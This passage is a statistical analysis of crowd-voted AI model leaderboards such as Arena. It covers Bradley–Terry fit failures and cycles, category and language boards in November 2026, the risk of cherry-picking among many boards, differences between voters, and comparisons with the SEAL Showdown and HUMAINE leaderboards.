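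If every pair of models has met, checking all loops of three is enough to detect any inconsistency. If some pairs have not met, a longer loop can be inconsistent even when every loop of three is consistent. Jiang and colleagues distinguish inconsistency in loops of three from inconsistency that appears only in longer loops because the two affect a ranking differently. In their illustration, a crowd of food lovers may disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet almost all prefer the second group to the first. Inconsistency within such small groups makes the order of closely ranked items unreliable but does not affect comparisons between items ranked far apart.

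### A model that wins both pairings and comes second

Xing gives an example in which the best-fitting scores rank model B above model A, even though A is favoured against B. Three models, A, B and C, meet equally often, and the log-odds are e for A against B, e for A against C, and 5e for B against C, where e is a small positive number. A is therefore favoured in both of its pairings. If one score per model could match all three results, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A would sum to zero, but they sum to e + 5e − e = 5e.

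With equal numbers of battles, the least-squares score of each model is simply its average log-odds against all three models, counting zero against itself:

- A: (0 + e + e) / 3 = 2e/3
- B: (−e + 0 + 5e) / 3 = 4e/3
- C: (−e − 5e + 0) / 3 = −2e

B comes first because of its large margin over C. The full Bradley–Terry fit gives almost the same scores when e is small, and the same order when e = 0.4. With e = 0.4, A beats B and C about 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair meets 100 times, A wins 120 battles and B wins 128. The fit puts B about 21 points ahead of A and predicts that B wins 53% of their battles, but B actually wins about 40%.

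Ranking B above A is correct if the reader wants to know which model wins more votes against this field as a whole. But someone choosing between the two would want the one most people prefer in a direct comparison, which is A. Without C in the pool, A would rank first.

The example is much more inconsistent than real Arena data. Its cyclic part is 5e/3 on each side of the triangle and makes up 31% of the total squared log-odds. Xing measured the same share on Arena, using the 57,477 votes in which deleting two can change which model ranks first. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total in this remaining data.

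Some cyclic share is inevitable, because random error in 74 win rates will not cancel around every loop. To estimate how much noise alone produces, Xing fitted ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, simulated votes from them 2,000 times with the same number of votes per pair, and measured the cyclic share each time. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and was rarely as high as the real one (p = 0.008). The evidence for an excess is weaker under other reasonable choices. The p-value rises to 0.046 with a minimum of 50 votes per pair, and to 0.06 when ties count as half wins.

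After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that the best scores lose 0.0013 bits of information per vote. By Xing's approximation, a pair's log-odds therefore typically depart from the formula by about 0.085, or 15 Arena points, which moves the win rate of an evenly matched pair by two percentage points. Fifteen points is small compared with the hundreds between the top and bottom of a board, but it is larger than Carbon's four-point lead over Argon in November 2026. If recent models depart from the formula by a similar amount, direct battles between neighbours could easily favour the lower-ranked one.

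Xing proposes limited attention as the cause. Voters may overlook a real difference that takes effort to check, so a large gap in quality can produce a nearly even vote. This would make votes look less decisive when models are hard to tell apart, whereas Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between near-copies look more decisive. Both could happen on Arena, for different kinds of pairs. Xing accepts that the cyclic share does not show what causes it.

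### Cycles and failures of addition

The cyclic part can be non-zero even when the pairwise winners form a consistent order. In Xing's example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, but the sizes of the margins don't add up. Statisticians call this consistency among winners weak stochastic transitivity. As Toyoda (2026) defines it in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least half the time. The Bradley–Terry model requires this and also fixes the margin between A and C, given the other two margins.

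Singh and Davidov (2026) point out in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that a true cycle requires the cyclic part to outweigh the differences in score. In the three-model example, the cyclic part of 5e/3 is enough to overturn B's fitted lead of 2e/3 over A, but too small to overturn A's lead of 8e/3 over C, which a cycle would also require. True cycles are therefore most likely among models with nearly equal scores.

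The multipliers that Bakshi and colleagues estimated break additivity but cannot create a cycle, because multiplying a lead by a positive number changes its size but not which model leads. They also cannot explain every discrepancy between related models. The two GPT-4 previews had nearly equal scores but an uneven head-to-head record, and multiplying a gap of nearly zero still gives nearly zero.

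Research on games shows both kinds of failure. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give an example much like Xing's, in which the first of three players narrowly beats the other two, the second easily beats the third, and Elo ranks the second player first. They propose giving each player a second score, called consistency, which multiplies the gap in strength. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. When they fitted this model to online chess games between strong players, keeping only pairs with more than 80 games, they found a fully transitive order. The strategy game StarCraft II was less transitive, as its players would expect, since some strategies counter others.

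Baseball results also don't fit a single scale. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) sorted pairs of American League teams into several levels of intransitivity. Its model predicted unseen games better than Bradley–Terry did.

Arena looks more like chess in this respect. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and Arena, and rejected it on all of them, with a p-value of 0.001 for Arena. They also compared how well rating systems predicted the next result, using log loss, a penalty that is lower for better predictions and 0.693 for a coin toss. On Arena, Elo scored 0.6607, a system that gives each model several numbers and allows cycles scored 0.6611, and one that tracks every pair separately scored 0.6619.

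Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success mainly to sparse data, because a system with more numbers to estimate needs more games. Sparse data may not fully explain the Arena result, because their dataset for the card game Hearthstone has about the same number of results per possible pair, roughly 180, and both of the more flexible systems beat Elo there. This suggests that Arena departs less from a single scale than Hearthstone does.

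None of this proves that Arena has no cycles. Most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so finding none may only mean that there were too few data, as Toyoda points out. Toyoda's own test assumes the opposite and can provide positive evidence of a consistent order. But it requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, and in Xing's sample only 74 of the 496 possible pairs had enough votes to include at all.

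### What a lab learns about its new version

The family effect has little effect on the overall ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues added their multipliers to the 2024 data, scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8 for any model. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. The scores are stable because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. An eight-point change would still be enough to change first place on a leaderboard as close as the one in November 2026.

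More elaborate models of preference also bring little improvement. Bakshi and colleagues tried several with hundreds of extra parameters, which barely improved predictions overall and did worse on pairs outside their training data. Reward models that allow for cycles have produced modest gains too. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a cyclic part to a small reward model improved its performance on one benchmark by 1.23%.

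The effect matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one, because the scores make the difference look smaller than it is. With a multiplier of 1.37, a 100-point lead means winning 69% of decisive votes instead of 64%, and a 20-point lead means 53.9% instead of 52.9%. If the new version is worse, the scores would understate that difference too.

Bakshi and colleagues simulated three ways of using a fixed number of decisive votes to estimate the new version's win rate against the old one. The table shows the typical error of each in percentage points.

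| Votes for the new version | Against unrelated models, ordinary formula | Against unrelated models, with the multiplier | Directly against the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With the ordinary formula, extra votes against other models soon stop reducing the error, because about 2.5 points of it come from the formula itself. Direct battles avoid this problem, and about 260 of them bring the typical error down to 3 points. These battles are also more informative than usual because related models are easier to tell apart. With a multiplier of 1.37, confirming a 20-point lead takes about 620 direct votes instead of nearly 1,200.

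The simulation assumes that the multipliers are known exactly, which makes the corrected scores look better than they would be in practice. When Bakshi and colleagues estimated the multipliers on the 2024 votes and applied them unchanged to the 2025 models, the predicted odds between related models went from slightly too even to slightly too lopsided, and predictions of the winner did not detectably improve. A lab would therefore do better to run the direct battles than to multiply the score gap by 1.37.

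## One week of boards in November 2026: what happens when votes are split by category

A model's chance of winning a battle also depends on the request. The same model may write good code and dull fiction, and a single Arena score averages the two. Arena therefore publishes category boards, which each rank models using only the votes in one category, as well as boards for other kinds of work. In November 2026 these boards had several different leaders.

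### Who led

The table shows the top two models on four boards for 9–15 November, with each model's margin of error and, where available, its number of votes. The figures come from Arena and IT之家's weekly report. Arena computes the multi-turn board from the text votes, using only conversations with more than one exchange. The last two boards have their own data.

| Board | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
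| Text, overall | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,526 ± 10 (4,273 votes) | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,522 ± 5 (20,779 votes) |
| Text, multi-turn | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,564 ± 25 (605 votes) | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,545 ± 12 (2,927 votes) |
| Web development | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,838 ± 21 (1,215 votes) | Claude Opus 5.5, 1,815 ± 12 (4,208 votes) |
| Agent tasks | Claude Fable 5.2, 30.5% ± 3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5, 19.5% ± 2.0 |

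On the agent board, models carry out tasks with software tools. The percentage, which Arena calls net improvement, estimates how much the choice of main model improves the agent's performance, separately from any helper models and the surrounding software. Fable 5.2 led that board by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. IT之家 also called Fable 5.2's 23-point lead in web development clear, but the margin of error on that lead is about 24 points, so it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

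A week later, on 22 November, the leaders of four text boards were as follows.

| Text board | Votes | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 9.24 million | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,520 |
| Software and IT | 3.09 million | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,549 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,548 |
| Creative writing | 1.51 million | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,525 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,521 |
| Mathematics | 0.73 million | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,537 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1,530 |

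These summaries don't include margins of error, but the previous week's figures allow a rough estimate. Argon's overall margin of error was 5 points. If its votes are split across topics in the same proportions as votes overall, its margin is about 12 points in creative writing and 18 in mathematics. Every lead in the table is smaller than the likely margin of error.

Some differences between topics look real. Meta's Muse Wonder was 3 points behind Argon on the software board but 33 points behind on Arena's creative writing board, where the margin of error on the gap is about 19 points.

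The top-ranked model for coding depends on the board. Carbon led the software board, where visitors judge written answers, and Fable 5.2 was not in the top 15. On the same day, Fable 5.2 was first by 107 points on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers agents doing coding work. By 4 December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the HTML board for web development with 1,854 points (Arena, 2026).

### How a prompt gets its categories

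Each prompt in Arena's public data has a language and one or more of ten task labels (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*). The labels are creative writing, creativity, complexity, domain knowledge, problem solving, real-world use, specificity, technical accuracy, code and mathematics. A request for a Python program that solves an equation could be labelled code, mathematics and problem solving, and one vote on it would then count in all three categories. The category shares therefore add up to more than 100%, and the boards are not independent.

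Scores on different boards are not comparable, as IT之家 notes every week, because each board is fitted separately and has its own zero point. On 22 November, a score of 1,527 was enough for first place overall but only 15th place on Arena's software board. Carbon's extra 22 points on that board therefore don't show that it is better at software than at other things. The treatment of ties also changes the scores. For the week of 9–15 November, Carbon had 1,526 points with ties and 1,550 on Arena's version without them.

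Gaps between models on the same board are more informative. Carbon led Claude Opus 4.7 by 26 points overall, 29 in creative writing and 9 in software. Carbon was not in the top 15 on the mathematics board, but it may not have been listed there, since Arena included 17 fewer models on that board than on the overall one.

The same model can also appear with different settings on different boards. Fable 5.2 is listed as "xHigh" on the web development board and as "Max" on the text and agent boards, so part of any difference between its results may come from the setting.

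### The overall winner depends on the mix of prompts

Suppose model A wins 60% of its coding battles against model B and 47% of the rest. If coding makes up a share c of their battles, A's overall win rate is

0.60c + 0.47(1 − c) = 0.47 + 0.13c

A wins 50.9% of battles and ranks higher when coding makes up 30% of prompts, but wins 49.0% and ranks lower when coding makes up 15%. The two models are level at 23%. On Arena's scale, the change from 15% to 30% moves A from about 7 points behind to about 6 points ahead, although neither model has changed.

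The actual share of coding on Arena depends on the definition. In early September 2026, the coding board used 26% to 29% of the votes for several leading models, according to IT之家. The software and IT board contained a third of all text votes in November. Either share is high enough for A to win in the example, but a modest change in the visitors or the labels could reverse the order.

No single mix of requests is right for everyone. For a software company with 80% coding requests, A would win 57% of battles, whereas a publisher with no coding requests would prefer B. This is the main argument for category boards, and the November results illustrate it. On Arena's overall text board of 22 November, Carbon was 25 points ahead of Fable 5.2, equivalent to winning about 54% of votes. On the web development board a week earlier, Fable 5.2 was 70 points ahead of Carbon, with a margin of error of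 about 26, and would be expected to win 60%. The overall ranking would have misled a company choosing a model to build websites.

### Thin slices

Scores based on fewer votes are less certain. Carbon's multi-turn score used about a seventh as many votes as its overall score, and its margin of error was 25 points rather than 10. That is 2.5 times as large, close to the 2.6 times (√7) expected because the margin usually grows with the square root of the reduction in votes.

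The ranks become uncertain even faster, because so many models have similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth on the overall board, with a rank spread of 3 to 10. On the multi-turn board it was 11th, with a spread of 3 to 41, so the drop of seven places could easily be noise.

Language boards can have even fewer votes per model. In December 2025, Arena's French board had 51,497 votes on 176 models. The leader had 377 votes and a margin of error of 33 points, so it could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 23. A French speaker could use the board to rule out weak models but not to choose the best one.

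### Many boards, many winners

Suppose five models are equally good and 20 independent boards rank them, with chance deciding each winner. A given model misses first place on any one board with probability 0.8, so the chance that it tops at least one is

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8%

There is a 94% chance that each of the five models tops at least one board. Every lab could then truthfully advertise a first place, but none of those results would help a customer choose between the models.

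Twenty is a realistic number of boards, since Arena's site menu listed 20 in November, including those for images and video but not counting the categories within text. Real boards don't all rank the same models, and those that share votes tend to have the same winner, so the 98.8% figure doesn't apply to them directly. With only five independent boards, the chance would still be 67%.

Categories with few votes make the problem worse. Among several equally good models, the one with the fewest votes is the most likely to come first, because its score varies most. It is also the most likely to come last, but its maker can choose not to report that. The winner's score also tends to be too high. If five equally good models each have a margin of error of 25 points, the highest of their scores will on average be about 15 points above the true value.

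Press coverage already switches between boards in this way. IT之家's 23 November headline included the debut of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at 18th on the agent board, in a week when no Chinese model was in the top 20 of the overall text board. The headline was accurate, and agent performance may well interest readers more than chat. But readers who see only the chosen board can't tell how many others the writer passed over.

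### Five rankings instead of one

Moondra and colleagues argue that a single global ranking hides disagreements between groups of voters, and propose replacing it with a small portfolio of rankings. Their data contain 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They grouped the votes by language, language family and task, and also by task within each language and each language family. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each group with at least 50 votes. Including the global ranking, this gave them 389 rankings to choose from.

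A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the actual winner at least a certain probability of winning, such as 70%. The researchers looked for the fewest rankings that together cover nearly all the votes. Their simpler algorithm starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then keeps adding the one that covers the most remaining votes until it reaches the target. Integer programming is slower but finds the smallest set, which sometimes has one fewer ranking.

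At one moderate threshold, five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it, and nobody has to choose that ranking in advance, so 96% coverage does not mean that the five rankings predicted 96% of votes correctly. If voters chose between A and B by tossing a coin, one ranking that gave A a 90% chance and another that gave B a 90% chance would together cover every vote, but they could not predict how anyone would vote.

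The researchers also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings. In a group with 50 votes, a ranking of 52 models has about as many adjustable scores as votes, so it can fit many of the votes by chance. A group may also have no comparisons linking some models to others. Moondra and colleagues mention an Italian creative writing group in which voters had compared the two models within each of two pairs, but had never compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The software still ranked all four models together.

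The global ranking's coverage is low partly because its predictions are appropriately close to 50%. It gave the actual winner a 70% chance or better in only about a tenth of votes. A 70% chance requires a lead of 147 points, which on the November board was the gap between first place and 194th. The researchers acknowledge that Arena often pairs models of similar strength, and 55% is the correct forecast if voters split 55 to 45 between two models.

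Two of the paper's other figures are also less damaging than they sound. It reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that a vote for A over B is matched with one for B over A. When A wins 64% of battles, 72% of the votes cancel, yet A has a substantial 100-point lead. The paper also calls the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable, saying that a 50-point gap between first and 50th place implies a win rate of 53%. Arena's formula gives 57% for that gap, and in November the intervals of the first and 50th models were 41 points apart.

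The evidence on language is stronger. Scores were spread much more widely in rankings by language than in rankings of random groups of votes, whereas rankings by task looked much like the global one. If the random groups were equally small, sparse data alone can't explain the wider spread. Grok 4 was among the top five models globally but came last of the 52 in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. If language matters more than task, splitting votes by task, as Arena's coding and creative writing boards do, may be less useful than splitting them by language.

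Measuring how much better the portfolio predicts new votes requires a fairer test, which would set some votes aside before fitting the rankings. The test would then choose a ranking for each of those votes from the prompt's language and task alone, and compare the portfolio's log loss with the global ranking's.

### Keeping the detail without the noise

Statisticians often handle thin slices by partial pooling, which starts from the overall result and moves towards the category result only as far as the data justify. For the gap between two models, the estimate is

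overall gap + w × (category gap − overall gap), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the category gap, and τ is the typical size of real differences between category gaps and overall gaps. An analyst can estimate τ from how much the gaps vary across categories beyond what noise would produce.

Carbon led Argon by 4 points overall and by 19 on the multi-turn board, where the standard error of the gap was about 14. If τ is 10 points, w is about one third, and the pooled estimate of Carbon's multi-turn lead is 9 points. With ten times as many multi-turn votes and the same observed gap, the estimate would rise to between 16 and 17. Pooling gives a model with an unusual strength in one category too little credit until it has collected enough votes there.

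Votes can also be split more finely than by category, down to single prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a dataset for ranking models on individual prompts, with 128,287 items and 53 models. Almost every prompt in it was given to only one pair of models, so a ranking for one prompt has to be based almost entirely on votes on other prompts.

Pooling doesn't stop a lab from searching through the boards for a win. A lab could avoid the suspicion that it had done so by naming the relevant board before it sees any results. In the example with five equal models, each model has a 20% chance of winning a board named in advance, but a 98.8% chance of winning at least one of the 20. Readers can also apply a stricter standard to a board chosen afterwards. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% across 20 comparisons, each comparison needs a margin of error about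 1.5 times as wide as usual, and narrowing it back to the usual width takes about 2.4 times as many votes.

An advance announcement is only useful if the board's definition stays the same. Outsiders can check this in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which gives dated notices of new boards and changes in method. On 26 October, for example, Arena began counting image battles from agent sessions in its image rankings and added a filter for viewing those battles separately.

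## Who votes: differences between voters and changes over time

Even when votes are sorted by type of request, an Arena score averages over differences between voters and changes in their judgement over time. Two visitors can enter the same prompt, read the same two answers and choose different ones, and the same visitor may judge more strictly a year later.

Arena publishes little about its voters. Its data don't include their ages, occupations or education, and Moondra and colleagues note that the 2025 release they used doesn't identify voters at all. An older log, which ends in August 2024, includes a scrambled identifier derived from each voter's network address. In that log, the most active 1% of identifiers accounted for 22% of the votes on models that stayed unchanged. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that in mid-2025 about 30% of votes followed an earlier vote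 in the same conversation, and that one conversation produced 118 votes.

### What the score averages when voters disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the voter. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when voters differ, fitting the formula ranks models by their average win rate against the others, provided all pairs of models meet equally often. The Borda count, a voting rule, produces the same ranking.

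Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that also covers unequal pools of opponents. It builds on the fact that the fit matches each model's predicted wins to its actual wins. For a model with score s, the predicted average win rate is

f(s) = average over all models in the pool of 1 / (1 + e^(z − s))

where z is the opponent's score, and a model's match against itself counts as a draw. Since f rises with s, the model with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

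The average depends on who votes. Suppose 60% of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone votes according to their ranking.

| Model | Average win rate with only A and B listed | Average win rate with C added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% |
| C | – | 20% |

Adding C puts B in first place, about 53 points ahead of A, because every voter prefers B to C. A still wins 60% of its battles against B. Xing's three-model example had the same pattern. Here each voter is consistent, and the inconsistency comes only from combining the two groups' votes.

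Adding one model has much less effect on a long leaderboard. With 200 models, adding C would move B relative to A by only one or two points. Adding several near-copies of C would have a larger effect because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, the fit treats the number of near-copies as if it were meaningful.

A vote records which answer someone preferred but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives low-income students of information about how to pay for college.

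Strength of feeling has some effect, because people with strong preferences vote more consistently. Suppose 70% of voters mildly prefer A and pick it 60% of the time, while 30% strongly prefer B and pick it 95% of the time. B then wins 56.5% of the votes, although most people prefer A. If the minority came to need B ten times as much, they could at most pick it every time, which would raise its share to 58%. The total also can't show whether B has a devoted minority or a slight advantage with everyone, because B would also get 56.5% if every voter picked it 56.5% of the time.

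Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited votes. The two orders agree when individual tastes vary around every model's average in the same way, so the problem is worst for models that divide people. Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count favours answers most people find acceptable over answers some love and others hate, and that its critics think this rewards blandness. Asking the same person to repeat a comparison would reveal more about how strongly they prefer one answer, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions a ranking by average benefit would need.

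### Separate rankings for 115 people

An early Arena dataset has 13,383 voters, of whom 115 voted in at least 25 battles. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for each of those 115 people. They compared each person's ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.43 when they ranked the models by Elo and only 0.04 when they used the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users.

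Gârbacea and colleagues have too little data to support so strong a conclusion. The average person entered 59 prompts, or about six battles for each of the 20 models. The researchers left out models that a person had never judged, and used a bootstrap to put 95% intervals around the average correlations. The intervals ran from 0.39 to 0.48 for Elo and from −0.01 to 0.10 for Bradley–Terry. Neither step shows how high the correlations would be if all 115 people had the same tastes.

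A rough calculation suggests they would still be far below 1. Suppose everyone agrees, and the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With six battles per model, chance adds an error of about 0.5/√6, or 20 points, so the expected correlation between one person's results and the truth is

0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.6

For someone with the minimum of 25 votes, it falls to 0.43, so the Elo result is not far below what voters with the same preferences would produce.

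The Bradley–Terry figure is unlikely to reflect taste. Both methods used the same votes, and if those votes were unrelated to the overall order, the Elo correlation would be near zero too. The Bradley–Terry fit probably failed, since a model that has won or lost all of its few battles has no finite score.

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict people's rankings from their topics and writing style. Their predictions had 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley–Terry than predicting the average ranking for everyone. But they tested the predictions on only 18 people and chose their network designs based on performance on the same 18, so the improvement is probably overstated.

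In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how widely tastes vary across the population, rather than fitting each person separately. They based the estimate on how votes changed with the features of the answers in 128,317 English-language battles. They then simulated users whose tastes varied to that degree and had them choose among ten models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but 53% of the simulated users had a different favourite.

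Giving each user their own favourite model beat always using Gemini 2.5 Pro only 55% of the time, which works out at about 59% among the users who received a different model. Even this may overstate the differences between people, because Fradkin and colleagues treated each battle as if it came from a new voter. One person who wants different things on different days therefore looks like several people with different tastes.

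### Making room for a minority

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues keep a single ranking but build it differently. In their example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The model with the earlier letter wins 60% of the votes in every pair, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks them from a to f. The top three models, a, b and c, are then the three worst for 40% of users.

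They also construct a second population of ten small groups with varied tastes. Votes on each pair again split 60 to 40, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and the same top three suits them all. No number of anonymous pairwise votes could distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a similar general result, that identifying hidden types of voter requires rankings of three or more answers. Linking several votes by the same person can provide that kind of information.

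Haghtalab and colleagues adopt a criterion called local stability. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k models on the list. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to each of a, b and c, which is over the 33% limit for a list of three. Moving f to third place fixes this. A full ranking must pass this test for every k.

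Their algorithm for choosing a list of k models asks each sampled user for several comparisons and works in rounds:

1. It finds a lottery over small sets of models that represents the current users approximately fairly.
2. From the sets in that lottery, it picks the one that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied.
3. It sets aside the users who are now satisfied and repeats the process for the rest, with smaller sets.

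The chosen sets together form the list. To produce a full ranking, the algorithm makes lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and adds the new names from each list in turn. A simpler version adds one model at a time.

The mathematical guarantee is weak for lists of practical length. It allows the share of dissatisfied users to be as high as about 16/k for a single list and about 64/k for a full ranking. For a top ten (k = 10), both limits are above 100%, so they don't restrict the share at all.

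The method did better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took Arena's 20 highest-ranked models and created a group of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, whose individual rankings varied around that category's ranking. When the users in each group were nearly unanimous, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with a lot it always passed. Both new rankings passed at every list length. Because the groups represent kinds of request rather than kinds of people, the simulation doesn't show that Arena's ranking neglects any actual group of voters.

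Using the method on Arena would require many more votes per person than its early voters cast, because the number of comparisons each user must make grows roughly with k. Seeing f in third place would help someone who plans to try several models, but would mislead someone looking for the third most popular model. The criterion has no effect on first place, because the limit is 100% for k = 1.

### Testing the defence with other publics

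Size alone doesn't establish that Arena's voters resemble the people who use AI, though its defenders can argue that a large public bringing its own questions does. Two other leaderboards with different voters provide a better test.

The SEAL Showdown leaderboard is run by Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Its voters are verified users of Scale's chat application, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). The HUMAINE leaderboard is run by Prolific, which recruits research participants. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in the US and UK to vote and weighted the results to match census data.

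| | Arena | SEAL Showdown | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anonymous visitors | Verified users of a chat application | Paid participants |
| Known background | Almost none | Median age 31; 89% have a degree | Age, ethnicity, politics, country |
| Models in a battle | Two that the platform picks | The user's current model and an opponent | Two that the platform picks |
| Length of conversation | Mostly one exchange | Varies; battles interrupt a chat | At least three exchanges |
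| Share of coding prompts | 26% | 12% | Not reported |

On Showdown, users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers a comparison, which they can decline before seeing the answers. If they accept, they see one answer from their current model and one from an opponent, without names. The conversation continues with the winning answer, and the application suggests switching to the winning model. Scale's regression includes a term for whether a model is the user's current one, in case that gives it an advantage.

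All three groups of voters liked Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average Arena voter preferred it to the other nine models that Fradkin and colleagues compared, on HUMAINE it had a 95.6% probability of being the best of 28 models, and it came first on Showdown before any adjustment for style. After Scale AI adjusted the Showdown results for length, formatting and loading time, GPT-5 Chat came first, Claude Opus 4.1 second and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth.

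The boards differ more further down. OpenAI's o3 was among the top five of 52 models in the Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used, but ninth of 13 on Showdown, with or without the style adjustments. This may be partly because o3 often sent Scale plain text without headings or bold type. Versions of Claude that reason at length before answering also gained little on Showdown. They did better on hard prompts, but Showdown's users rarely asked hard questions.

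The way battles arise can change a leaderboard's ranking even if the voters are the same. When Arena visitors continue a conversation after voting, two new models take over and are given the earlier winning answer. LMArena found that Gemini models won less often in these later battles and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate fell much less when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model. All of Showdown's battles take place inside existing conversations, so differences between its ranking and Arena's don't necessarily reflect differences in voters' tastes.

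HUMAINE, which has better evidence on the voters themselves, found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Only 7% of Showdown's users are 55 or over, so older people's lower opinion of Magistral would have little effect on a leaderboard with similar voters.

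*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also reports that groups of voters had opposite preferences on many pairs of models, in both Arena and HUMAINE data. Some of these reversals must be due to chance. One ethnic group in the paper's HUMAINE sample cast 1,392 votes on 15 models, or about 13 per pair, and the less popular of two similar models can easily win a majority of 13 votes.

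The defence therefore holds up fairly well for the leading model of 2025 but less well for the order below it. HUMAINE is a stronger check than Showdown, whose young, educated users may share the biases of Arena's users. But HUMAINE covers only two countries, and the evidence from Arena's language groups suggests that differences across the world are larger. Petrova and colleagues could correct for an unrepresentative sample because they knew their participants' demographics. Arena would have to ask its voters for this information to make the same correction.

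### Experts, crowds and facts

Experts can agree with the crowd about as often as they agree with each other. On *BigCodeArena* (2025), a platform where people compare AI-written programs by running them, two experienced programmers rejudged 470 of the conversations. One agreed with the original votes 80% of the time and the other 86%, and they agreed with each other 83% of the time. However, these voters could see whether a program worked, which is easier than judging an answer about medicine or law.

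Much of the remaining disagreement is about when to call a tie. *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares AI agents that use websites, had new raters judge earlier battles. Their majority verdict matched the original vote only 63% of the time, but 100% of the time when the researchers excluded ties.

Raters can often disagree about single answers and still produce the same ranking of models. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a dataset in which both crowdworkers and experts had compared answers. Two experts judging the same item disagreed half the time, yet the experts' labels and the crowd's labels ranked the models in the same order. The paper's subtitle is a warning that small leaderboards can hide such disagreement. When there are only a few well-separated models, two groups of raters can differ considerably before any model changes place. At the top of Arena, smaller differences can change the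 order.

Voters can agree with each other without checking facts. Arena's data can show whether accurate answers win, though not whether a voter looked anything up. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI model score the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, then estimated the effect of accuracy on votes while holding fixed the answer's style and the model that wrote it. They found that voters punish bad errors but are much less sensitive to the difference between a good answer and a perfect one. For a voter with average tastes, an answer scored 7 beat one scored 3 in 73% of votes, but a perfect answer beat one scored 7 in only 57%. These are leads of 173 and 49 points on Arena's scale.

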